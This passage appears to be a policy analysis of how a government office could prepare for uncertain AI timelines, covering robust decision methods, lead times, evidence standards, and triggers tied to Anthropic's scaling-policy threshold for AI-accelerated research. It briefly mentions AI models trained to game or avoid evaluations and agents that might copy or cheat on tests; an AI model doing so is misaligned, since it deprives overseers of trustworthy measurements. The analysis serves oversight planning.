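The office can still go through the steps by hand. It begins with one measure, building a team to test AI models for dangerous abilities, which takes 12 months. It considers ten arrival dates for the AI, every six months from mid-2027 to the end of 2031, and five lengths of warning for each date (3, 6, 9, 12 and 18 months), which makes 50 futures. All the figures in this example are invented.

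| Option | Futures in which the office is ready | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a warning, then build the team | 18 | The warning is shorter than 12 months, or the AI arrives before the end of 2027 |
| Spend six months on the team now and finish it after a warning | 36 | The warning is shorter than six months, or the AI arrives before the end of 2027 |
| Build the whole team now | 45 | The AI arrives before the end of 2027 |
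| Build the whole team now and keep outside evaluators on contract | 50 | Never, though the outside evaluators can do only simpler tests |

Building the team now fails only if the AI comes very early, so in the last option the office also adds a measure that will be ready within three months.

These counts aren't probabilities. Building the whole team now works in 90% of the futures, but only because the office listed just one date before the end of 2027. The adviser thinks there is a 45% chance that the AI arrives during 2027. The column showing when each option fails is more useful than the count, because it doesn't change if the office adds more late dates to the list.

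The office then compares different measures in three futures. Two of these come from splitting what it earlier called slow progress. In the "slow" future, the AI arrives between 2029 and 2035, and in the "stalled" future, AI hardly improves on today's. The entries are judgments the office invented.

| Measure | Fast progress | Slow progress | Stalled progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team that tests AI models | Badly needed, and may be late | Gains experience before the AI arrives | Still checks today's models |
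| A legal power to halt a training run | Could prevent the worst damage | Rarely needed at first, and a later government might misuse it | No benefit, and the same risk of misuse |
| Retraining for displaced workers | Takes too long to build | Works well | Few people need it |
| A licence for every AI developer | The law may come too late | Time to correct mistakes, but small companies may have closed | Protects large companies for no benefit |

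Only the testing team is acceptable in all three columns, but the office can improve some of the other preparations. It can give the power to halt training an expiry date and require a judge's approval to use it, which reduces the risk of misuse. It can combine retraining with cash payments, which can start much sooner. Limiting licences to the few largest developers would spare small companies, but it wouldn't bring the law into force any sooner.

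### How little the method has been used on AI

Analysts have rarely used RDM for AI policy. Lempert lists water, energy and coastal protection as the areas in which RAND uses it.

The closest real case concerns self-driving cars. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing the cars on the road early with waiting until they were nearly perfect. They modeled 500 futures that differed in factors such as how fast the cars improved and how quickly people bought them. Allowing the cars early saved more lives in the long term in every future, and in the near term in most. In one modeled example, putting cars on sale in 2020, when they were 10% safer than the average driver, saved 1.1 million lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 if sales waited until 2040.

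RDM analysts hope for a result that holds in all 500 futures, but such a result depends on what the futures have in common. In the model, self-driving cars improve with driving experience, so early sales make them safer sooner. Kalra warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, so she thought the right answer was probably somewhere in between. Her husband ran a company that developed self-driving vehicles, though RAND states that neither he nor his companies influenced the work.

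*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses parts of the method to search through combinations of measures against three harms from AI in the media. For political manipulation alone, members of the public had proposed 31 measures, which can be combined in just over 2 billion ways. A language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a given combination were in force, and a separate step scored how much less severe the harm then seemed. A search program kept the combinations that scored well on harm, cost and public support. It picked only a few cheap and popular measures when the three counted equally, but many measures when harm counted most.

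This method helps find options but doesn't test whether they are robust. Barnett and colleagues varied the weights on the three goals, whereas an RDM study would also vary how fast AI progresses. They measured how much harm people would perceive rather than how much would occur, and they estimated the costs themselves.

Two other groups test policies with scenarios or games. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the *AI 2027* forecasters describe trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better, and they report that many proposals fail this test. Girven describes simulations, drawing on war games and classroom exercises, that let officials test their assumptions about AGI. Both methods can expose a gap that wouldn't show up in a model, such as an agency with no authority to act. But a few scenarios can't show how often a policy fails, and a writer who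 likes a policy may write a scenario in which it succeeds too easily.

The computer scientist Isaak Mengesha argues for RDM more directly. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), he objects that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and contain little about what happens if prevention fails. He proposes a public registry of scenarios, where companies and agencies would each file in advance how they would respond. He doesn't test the proposal in a model, so although the office can borrow RDM's steps, it can't look up which AI policies have passed such a test.

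### Measures for every timeline

Sarma and colleagues sort measures by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. They consider some worthwhile whether AGI comes in 2030, in 2050 or through methods nobody uses yet. For governments, these are technical staff, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for working with other countries. All of them help a government understand what is happening without requiring it to guess which technology will succeed.

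Other measures make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near future make sense if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues don't reject such measures, but they want governments to state openly which timeline they are assuming and to review that assumption.

The right timing depends on the kind of preparation. Security measures should be planned for the earlier plausible dates. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive. Governments can adjust help for workers as the labour market changes, but they have to build the system for delivering it years in advance.

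That last case shows why the office needs to know each measure's lead time, the time from deciding on it to having it work. The office can wait for a sign that a measure is needed only if the sign would come early enough to finish the work, which is more likely when the lead time is short. When the lead time is long, the office may be able to do the slow part now and leave the rest until later, as it could with the testing team.

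The office also asks whether it could undo the step. If a contract with evaluators proves unnecessary, the office can let it expire. A new licensing system is harder to remove, because the companies that benefit from it will defend it and officials' jobs will depend on it. Inaction can also be irreversible, because nobody can take back the copies if a company releases a dangerous model for anyone to download.

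The tests work best together. The office starts now on measures that take a long time and are easy to undo. If a slow measure is hard to undo, the office does only the preparatory work, such as drafting a law without passing it. It can leave quick measures until later, unless they protect against a very early arrival.

| Measure | Cost | Lead time | Could the office undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff to test AI models | $12 million | 12 months | Yes, when contracts end |
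| Secure computers, and agreements for access to companies' models | $5 million | 6 months | Mostly |
| Monitoring how much AI speeds up AI research | $3 million | 3 months | Yes |
| Outside evaluators on contract | $2 million | 3 months | Yes |
| Detailed plans for cash support and retraining | $2 million | 6 months for the plans, two years for the schemes | The plans, yes; the schemes, with difficulty |
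| A draft law on halting dangerous training runs | $1 million | 4 months to draft, a year or more to pass | The draft, yes; the law, with difficulty |

These invented costs add up to $25 million. The office buys everything on the list but puts off the retraining schemes and the law itself until there is a sign they are needed.

Even these preparations may come too late. Sarma and colleagues warn that on the shortest credible timelines, many preparations won't be ready, and they advise governments to begin immediately and put quick measures first. This is another reason to pay for outside evaluators, which would seem wasteful if the office assumed its own team would be ready in time.

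### Whether preparing too little is the worse mistake

People often argue that governments should plan for an early arrival because preparing too little would cost more than preparing too much. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that can do severe damage may arrive within a few years.
2. Preparation that starts now would prevent much of the damage, and preparation that starts later might not be ready.
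3. If the AI arrives much later, or never, the early preparation will have cost little, because most of it is useful anyway.
4. So governments should prepare for the early date.

The second premise holds only if people can change the risk. Amodei argues that they can, because the risk depends heavily on how companies train and test their models and on how societies govern them. He disagrees with those who think of building AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

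The third premise holds for some measures but not others. Sarma and colleagues imagine a government that starts preparing in the 2020s for AI that doesn't arrive until 2050. Investing in evaluators, technical staff and monitoring would give it useful institutions for those 25 years, whereas imposing strict controls on research would restrict research for just as long.

Critics reply that money and staff devoted to a speculative danger can't go to present problems. The office may be shorter of staff than of money. An engineer who tests models for a danger that never appears could have been finding faults in software that hospitals use today. The objection is weaker when the same person can do both kinds of work, which is one reason to hire staff with general skills.

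Early rules can also entrench the companies that already lead. A large company can afford a compliance department more easily than a start-up can, and limits on openly available models would leave more power with a few developers. Sarma and colleagues list both among the drawbacks of regulating too soon. This objection applies much more to licences than to the office's own purchases, since hiring evaluators doesn't require anything of start-ups.

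Waiting also deprives people of benefits. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. In the example from the study of self-driving cars, waiting until the cars were nearly perfect led to more than 500,000 deaths that earlier use would have prevented. But a faulty car harms a few people at a time, and its maker can fix the rest of the fleet. The example is therefore a good reason not to delay a medical AI until it is perfect, but a much weaker reason to hurry with a system that might do worldwide damage before anyone could correct it.

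Finally, the argument could justify almost any spending, since someone can always point to a worse disaster that a further precaution might prevent. The office's own table of losses supports the argument when the choice is between waiting and moderate preparation, because preparing too little is clearly the worse mistake there. But when the choice is between moderate and full preparation, preparing too much is worse, unless the damage is well above 100 units and preparation still prevents the same share of it.

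The office therefore has to make the argument again for each further increase in spending. The argument supports the $25 million well, but it doesn't support strict licensing without separate evidence that licences would prevent enough damage to outweigh their costs.

### Resilience, pacing, a pause or restraint

The same tests help with the larger dispute about what governments should do. Each main position relies on an assumption about how fast AI will progress, so the office asks what would happen if that assumption were wrong.

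Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for resilience, a society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. They think AI is transformative, but expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit its effects more than AI's abilities do. They want a broad range of defences, of which making AI systems behave well is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected. Kapoor and Narayanan made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

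Resilience is useful even if progress is slower than expected, because hospitals with backup systems and companies that repair their software quickly are better off anyway. The case for it is weaker if progress is very fast, because institutions take years to reform, and an AI that replaced the researchers at one company wouldn't have to wait for the rest of society to adopt it. Still, fast progress would also make accidents more likely, which makes the ability to recover more valuable. Mengesha makes this point about prevention in general, noting that even measures that are about 99% reliable are unlikely to contain every failure. Resilience is therefore worth building on any timeline, but it isn't enough if the damage could be irreversible.

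Amodei assumes that AI is already speeding up its own development and that governments are slow to react, a point he makes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In November he outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

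If progress stalls, the waiting rule would do almost no harm, because no company will have a much stronger model, though the assessments and inspections would still cost money. If progress is faster than Amodei expects, the wait may be too short. At the fastest pace the office considered plausible, software efficiency doubles about every two and a half months, so a 90-day wait would hold back little more than one doubling. The power to block training would then matter much more than the wait.

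The plan also depends on who applies it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown could therefore benefit the company, which is a reason for someone else to write the rules but doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake. Politics is a more immediate obstacle. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that other leading developers backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's November proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

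Advocates of a pause want developers to stop training more powerful systems until they can show that doing so is safe. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the companies carried on. Supporters assume that AI's abilities are improving faster than the methods for controlling it, and that extra time would let those methods catch up. If they are right, a pause would protect people better than resilience or a 90-day wait.

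If dangerous AI is decades away, a pause would delay medicines and other benefits for little gain in safety. If it is only months away, countries may not have time to agree on a pause and check that everyone is keeping to it. A pause is also harder to undo than it looks. A government can lift it in a day, but progress could then jump if companies have kept buying chips. Amodei opposes a general pause. The office could reasonably prepare for one without calling for it, since ways of checking who is training what take a long time to develop and would also help enforce a slower pace.

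Opponents of early regulation assume that harm will appear gradually enough for lawmakers to see it and respond. They can point to laws that targeted the wrong things. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. If progress is slow or stalls, holding off on regulation avoids such mistakes and keeps the market open to small companies.

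If progress is fast, restraint does worst of the four, because laws take years. Most of the European policy experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) expected AI to develop faster than governments could regulate it over the next decade. Opponents of regulation can protect themselves against being wrong, without giving up their position, by supporting testing, monitoring and draft laws now, none of which restricts a company.

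The office's purchases would be useful under any of these policies. Evaluators could look for weaknesses that society needs to guard against, enforce a waiting period, verify that a pause is being observed, or supply the evidence that opponents of early regulation want to see first.

### How much evidence to wait for

The dispute between those opponents and everyone else is partly about evidence. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about its risks is slow to appear. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work or aren't needed, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

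One of the European experts noted that the AI Act took several years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed and too early. They could be right, because a rule based on weak evidence may target the wrong danger, and the government that passed it may be slow to admit the mistake.

Sarma and colleagues, by contrast, argue that waiting for experts to agree isn't a workable policy, because they may keep disagreeing until a disaster happens, since the disaster itself would be the most convincing evidence. Mengesha adds that nuclear safety and public health built their systems for coordinating in a crisis over decades of practice, often after accidents, and that there may not be time to do the same for AI.

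He also cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a shared loss. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Each expected the others to hold back. If companies and governments behave the same way, uncertainty about AI's dangers will lead them to do too little. But players in an experiment risk much less than governments do, so the results are a reason for concern more than a prediction.

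The office can estimate how much it would lose by waiting. Suppose it could delay all preparation for a year and would then know whether the AI was coming by the end of 2028. Its working estimate of 33% splits into about 19% for 2027 and 14% for 2028, if it spreads the probability as the adviser does. If the AI arrived during the year of waiting, the office would lose 100 units. If the AI were coming in 2028, the office would prepare fully and lose 25. Otherwise it would lose nothing. The expected loss from waiting is 0.19 × 100 + 0.14 × 25, or 22.5 units, compared with 13.3 for moderate preparation now.

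Waiting for perfect evidence would be better only if the chance of arrival during that year were below 6.7%. Real evidence would be far from perfect, so the threshold should be even lower. The calculation also favors waiting by assuming that preparation works as soon as the office pays for it. Delay is therefore reasonable for someone who is confident that nothing will happen in 2027, but not for someone who merely finds the evidence unclear.

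The standard of evidence should also depend on the measure. A plausible danger is almost enough to justify a $3 million monitoring programme that the office can cancel, but a law that could shut down a company's research needs much stronger evidence, unless the danger is both severe and close. Some measures produce the missing evidence. Evaluators find out what models can do, and monitoring shows whether AI is speeding up its own development.

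However, gathering evidence can become an excuse for never acting. A government that always wants one more study has in practice chosen to wait, without having to defend that choice. So when the office pays for the monitoring programme, it also sets 30 June 2027 as the date for the first results and commits to deciding then whether to send the draft law to ministers.

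## Setting the signs that should change the plan

The office must now choose its triggers, the signs that would start the measures it has put off (the retraining schemes and the law on training runs) or release the remaining $75 million of its budget. It must also decide how early each trigger has to appear.

### How an adaptive plan works

Water planners have used triggers more than most people. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* explains one of their methods, dynamic adaptive policy pathways:

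1. Planners agree on what counts as success and list what they are unsure about.
2. They work out the conditions in which the present policy would stop being good enough, and roughly when that might happen.
3. They do the same for each alternative.
4. They join the alternatives into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one stops working.
5. They choose what to do at once, what to monitor, and which values will tell them to take the next step.

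In a simplified example, the present policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners have four possible replacements. Two would work for the next 100 years. A third would last only about five years before planners had to switch again. The fourth would fail in only one climate scenario. A short-lived action can still be a sensible choice if it is cheap and leaves the others open. Using outside evaluators until the office's own team is ready is an action of this kind.

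London's flood defences are the best-known precedent. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river, has protected the city since 1982, but rising seas will eventually make it inadequate. The Environment Agency might waste billions of pounds if it built a much larger barrier at once, but it might not have time to build one if it waited until it was certain how fast the sea was rising.

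In its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, the agency divided the work into dated stages. It would first maintain the existing walls and gates, then raise the walls, and later decide whether to improve or replace the barrier. Meanwhile, it would keep land free for the later works. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flow and the condition of the defences, to see whether the dates need to change. It reviews the plan every five years and updates it every ten.

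In 2023 the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, which still left 27 years to do the work. It also aims to decide on the barrier's future by 2040, so that any replacement is working by 2070.

The office will have much less time than the agency. Suppose a barrier fails once the sea is 60 centimetres higher, the sea rises by one centimetre a year and a new barrier takes 30 years to build (invented figures). The agency should start building when the sea has risen 30 centimetres, halfway to the dangerous level. If a measure of AI's abilities doubles every four months, it reaches the dangerous level four months after passing the halfway point. In the five years between the agency's reviews, the measure would double 15 times and grow more than 30,000-fold.

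Data on AI are also harder to get than data on the Thames. AI companies hold the most important data, and they can train a model to do well on a test or keep it away from the testers. Anyone with a tide gauge can measure the Thames, and measuring it doesn't change the water level. Specialists also disagree about how capable AI must be before it is dangerous, whereas engineers know how high the barrier is.

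### When a trigger must fire

The warning that a trigger gives depends on how many doublings separate it from the dangerous level. If D is the time each doubling takes:

warning = D × log₂(dangerous level / trigger level)

If D is four months, a trigger at one-eighth of the dangerous level is three doublings away and gives 12 months' warning. To find the right trigger for a preparation with a lead time of L, the office turns the formula round:

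trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(L / D)

At a doubling time of four months, a preparation that takes 18 months has to start 4.5 doublings before the dangerous level, so its trigger should be set at about 1/23 of that level. If progress then becomes twice as fast, every trigger will give half as much warning time.

| Lead time | Trigger if doublings take four months | Warning from that trigger if they take two | Trigger needed if they take two |
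|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 1/3 | 3 months | 1/8 |
| 12 months | 1/8 | 6 months | 1/64 |
| 18 months | About 1/23 | 9 months | 1/512 |
| 24 months | 1/64 | 12 months | 1/4,096 |

Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, at an 80% success rate. If preparing takes 18 months, the trigger would be a horizon of about 88 hours if horizons double every four months, but only 3.9 hours if they double every two. METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours in May, so AI has probably passed 3.9 hours already. If the office expected two-month doublings, it would have to start preparing immediately or accept that it might be late.

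The lead time includes measuring the AI and deciding what to do, as well as the work itself. If evaluators need two months to measure the AI, ministers need one month to decide and the work takes 12 months, the lead time is 15 months. The trigger should then be set at about 1/13 of the dangerous level instead of 1/8.

Progress may also speed up after the trigger fires. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a trigger at one-eighth gives about 11 months' warning instead of 12, and a trigger at 1/23 gives 15 months instead of 18.

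The dangerous level is the least certain number in the calculation. If AI becomes dangerous at a quarter of the level the office assumed, the warning loses two doublings and shrinks from 12 months to four. If the true level is four times as high, the office acts eight months too early. Acting early does little harm if a measure is cheap and easy to undo, so the office should set low triggers for such measures. It can split an expensive measure, starting the design at a low trigger and the construction at a higher one.

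### What makes a trigger usable

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would require governments to rethink plans based on long timelines. One is AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. The other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Both signs need more detail before anyone can act on them. Suppose "several weeks" means 120 working hours. In May, AI's time horizon was 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3.1 hours at 80%. If time horizons double every four months, AI would reach 120 hours in about April 2027 at the 50% rate and February 2028 at the 80% rate. Requiring 80% instead of 50% therefore delays the trigger by almost ten months. The second sign is also ambiguous, because "half of AI research" could mean half the hours, half the tasks or half the value of the results.

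A company may also find ways to pass or avoid a test. Testers can make this harder by keeping their tasks secret and replacing them often.

Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect signs instead of relying on one. Suppose each of three signs would appear in time for 80% of real dangers and would give a false alarm 20% of the time. If the office acts when any two of them appear, it catches about 90% of the dangers and has a false alarm about 10% of the time. This assumes the signs are independent. If all three come from one company's data, they may all be wrong together.

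Someone independent has to see the evidence early. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a trigger based on public models fires late. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment of Anthropic was the day most employees gained access to a model. Sarma and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to track how much of their research AI does, but may not want to share the results with rivals or regulators. Outsiders' estimates, based on indirect signs, would be much less reliable.

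Anthropic has offered to publish some measurements of its own AI development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These measurements would be a better basis than benchmark scores for deciding when to change the plan, provided the evaluators can check them.

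Finally, a trigger needs an action, a deadline and a named person who has to act. Otherwise officials can agree that AI has crossed the threshold and then do nothing.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have written triggers into their own safety policies. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if its AI gains a certain dangerous ability. The company can postpone expensive safeguards until they are needed, and the public knows in advance what the company should do.

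Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of AI ability and the safeguards each level required, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level. Policies like this one later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

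The structure resembles the Thames plan, but one company chooses the threshold, measures its own models against it and decides whether they have crossed it. The company can also rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, when it adopted a substantially different version. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent, and lists four further versions that took effect between April and July.

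### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

One threshold in the policy concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. Readers had found the February wording unclear, so in April Anthropic added a clearer definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In Cotra's paraphrase, the company meets the threshold when two things are true:

1. It observes or expects overall progress in AI's abilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
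2. The cause is plausibly AI's automation of that research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Within four months, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had met it. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) follows what the company told investors as it prepared to go public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and Cotra provide the outside judgments.

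| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in public | AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic, in the private version | The best estimate was just under 2, and more likely too high than too low, but it was plausible that the true figure was above 2 |
| Early November | Anthropic, to investors | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
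| 5 November | METR | Models from mid-July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold already, though the risk of catastrophe from them was low |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on its new model Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, to investors | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build |

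Zinner points out that Anthropic's last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But a trigger that allows both answers within two days is hard to act on. Because "observes or expects" covers both measurements and forecasts, someone looking only at current models can say that the threshold is still ahead, while someone looking at the next generation can say that the company has crossed it.

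People also have to agree on the earlier rate. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the result as a comparison with a year ago. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, so someone must judge when that was. Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year on average before the acceleration, but 20 a year during their best sustained period, and now gain 30. Progress has doubled by the first comparison but is only 1.5 times as fast by the second. (These figures are invented.)

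The August disagreement was over an even smaller difference. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If METR's later range of 1.3 to 3 is treated as an 80% interval on a logarithmic scale, with 1.97 in the middle, there is about a 48% chance that the pace of progress had at least doubled, which a report of "not yet" would leave out.

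A better threshold would state how sure people have to be of a doubling. With the same spread, a threshold set at a 25% chance of a doubling would be crossed when the best estimate reached 1.6. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in late September, and a later estimate was about 1.7. With this threshold, the company would have been warned before the estimate reached 2.

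If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic's models crossed the threshold by mid-July, almost four months before the company announced it. With four-month doublings, a preparation that needed 12 months' warning would have lost a third of that time. METR's conclusion that the risk was low doesn't make the delay harmless, because the threshold is meant to give warning while the risk is still low.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, notes that Anthropic was less confident than before that the risk from automated research was low, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. Anthropic's earlier evidence had also been weak. In May, METR reported that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a no and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the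 risk at the time was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report.

### What outsiders can do with redacted evidence

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the company's redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Publishing them might also speed up the progress that the threshold is meant to warn about. But METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

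The published data can be read in other ways. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph in several ways and suggested that Anthropic's models had jumped when Mythos arrived and then improved 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump without an acceleration, but this reading includes both. A government that acts only when the pace of progress doubles would act on METR's reading but might not act on this one. Outsiders cannot settle the question while the evidence is hidden, and Mowshowitz favours a suggestion that Congress use its legal powers to obtain it.

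Governments can still use a trigger based on secret data if someone they trust sees all of it and publishes a yes or no that the company can't block. METR came close to this arrangement, since it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. A yes or no would have been clearer if Anthropic and METR had agreed beforehand on the baseline, the required probability and the date of the measurement, which they could have done without revealing trade secrets.

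The office would also need to know what to do if the answer is yes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy on how quickly AI development should proceed. If Anthropic keeps to that date, it will finish the policy about two months after announcing that it had met a threshold for fast progress. The company already had other safeguards and has reportedly delayed training its next model. But planners should decide on the response before a threshold is met, because deciding afterwards uses up warning time.

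### Automatic triggers or judgment

An automatic trigger, or tripwire, starts an action without a further decision. Sarma and colleagues instead recommend triggers for reassessment, which prompt people to revise their assumptions before deciding what to do. They also want governments to ask whether a new ability changes the real danger. For example, a tripwire set to a hacking score would go off when AI became good at finding faults in software, whether that helped attackers or helped defenders more by letting them repair the faults first.

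Measurement error is another reason for caution. METR's estimate of the benchmark speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the statistical assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well. If a law automatically halted training at 2, whether a company had to stop could depend on which assumption was used.

Tripwires can also discourage honesty. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of Anthropic's regular risk reports, but came to value them because they contained alarming information the company didn't have to disclose. A company that expected each admission to shut down a project would have a strong reason to disclose less.

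The argument against discretion is that it makes thresholds less binding. The people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed often stand to lose by acting on it, and they can nearly always ask for one more result. They can also change the threshold. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee defended the company's move away from "hard commitments", and pointed out that it had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that outsiders should never have relied on the promise as they would on a law.

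The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. The company was slow to acknowledge a doubling in August, but in November it declared the threshold met based on models it expected, rather than waiting for one that clearly met it. It made that declaration in a document for investors, where misleading statements can have legal consequences. Discretion may therefore work better when someone can penalise a misleading answer.

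The office needs both kinds of trigger. An action that takes few resources and is easy to undo can start automatically, because a false alarm does little damage. An action that could close a company's project needs a human decision, but the trigger can set a deadline for that decision and require people to publish their reasons if they choose not to act.

### The office's three triggers

The office writes down three triggers. The figures and the people are invented.

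| Sign | Action | Who must act | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the three outside evaluators think it more likely than not that a leading company's models have improved at least twice as fast over six months as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 | Send the draft law on halting training runs to ministers within 14 days | The head of policy | Two later assessments in a row put the pace below 1.3 times the old rate |
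| AI reaches a time horizon of 31 hours at an 80% success rate on the evaluators' secret tasks | Start building the systems for cash support and retraining within 30 days | The head of employment planning | The horizon fails to double in the following 12 months |
| AI agents working alone match a recent human training method that they have never seen, in at least two of five tests | Release the remaining $75 million within 30 days | The finance director | New tests show that the agents copied or cheated, in which case the office keeps what it hasn't spent |

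The first trigger is deliberately low. Going by METR's view of Anthropic, the company is already close to it, so the trigger may fire as soon as the evaluators are at work and the draft law is ready, in about April. Parliament could take a year or more to pass the law. Sending ministers the draft doesn't stop anyone's research, and they can still decline to propose it, so the office makes this step automatic.

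The office used the lead-time formula to set the second trigger. The schemes take 24 months to build, which is six doublings at four months each, so the trigger should be 1/64 of the 2,000-hour horizon, or about 31 hours. AI would reach that in about June 2027. If doublings take only two months by then, the office will have 12 months instead of 24, so it will start the cash payments before the retraining.

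The third trigger decides whether the office moves from moderate to full preparation. With a 10% chance of the larger damage figure, full preparation has the lower expected loss once the chance of fast progress exceeds about 39%. The office's current estimate is 33%, so a sign with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 would change its choice. The office judges that success in two of five tests would be twice as likely if the AI were coming by the end of 2028 as if it were not, so that result would raise its estimate to about 50%. In Epoch AI's single test of this kind, no agent unfamiliar with the human method came close to matching it. If the trigger is met, the finance director has to release the money unless ministers publish reasons for refusing.

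The companies might refuse to let the evaluators in. When the office scores its adviser's forecast, it will count a refusal as no result. For the first trigger, the office will treat a refusal by all the leading companies as if the sign had appeared, because otherwise they could block the trigger by withholding data. It wouldn't apply this rule to an order halting a company's training, since a missing document is weak evidence of danger.

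The office checks all three signs every month. A measure that doubles every four months grows about 19% between monthly checks and eightfold between annual ones. Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s.

The full review is on 30 June 2027, when the first results from the monitoring programme are due. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude will be leading Anthropic's internal research by about then. The office will repeat its estimates of the doubling time and the dangerous level, recalculate the triggers and, if the first trigger hasn't fired, decide whether to send ministers the draft law anyway. It will bring the review forward if governments or companies delay the training of new models by more than three months, because its 33% estimate assumes that they won't.

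Between reviews, officials can make a trigger fire earlier but not later. At a review they can move it in either direction, but they have to publish the old value beside the new one and explain the change. If a trigger has already fired, they can't change it until they have carried out its action or published their reasons for refusing.
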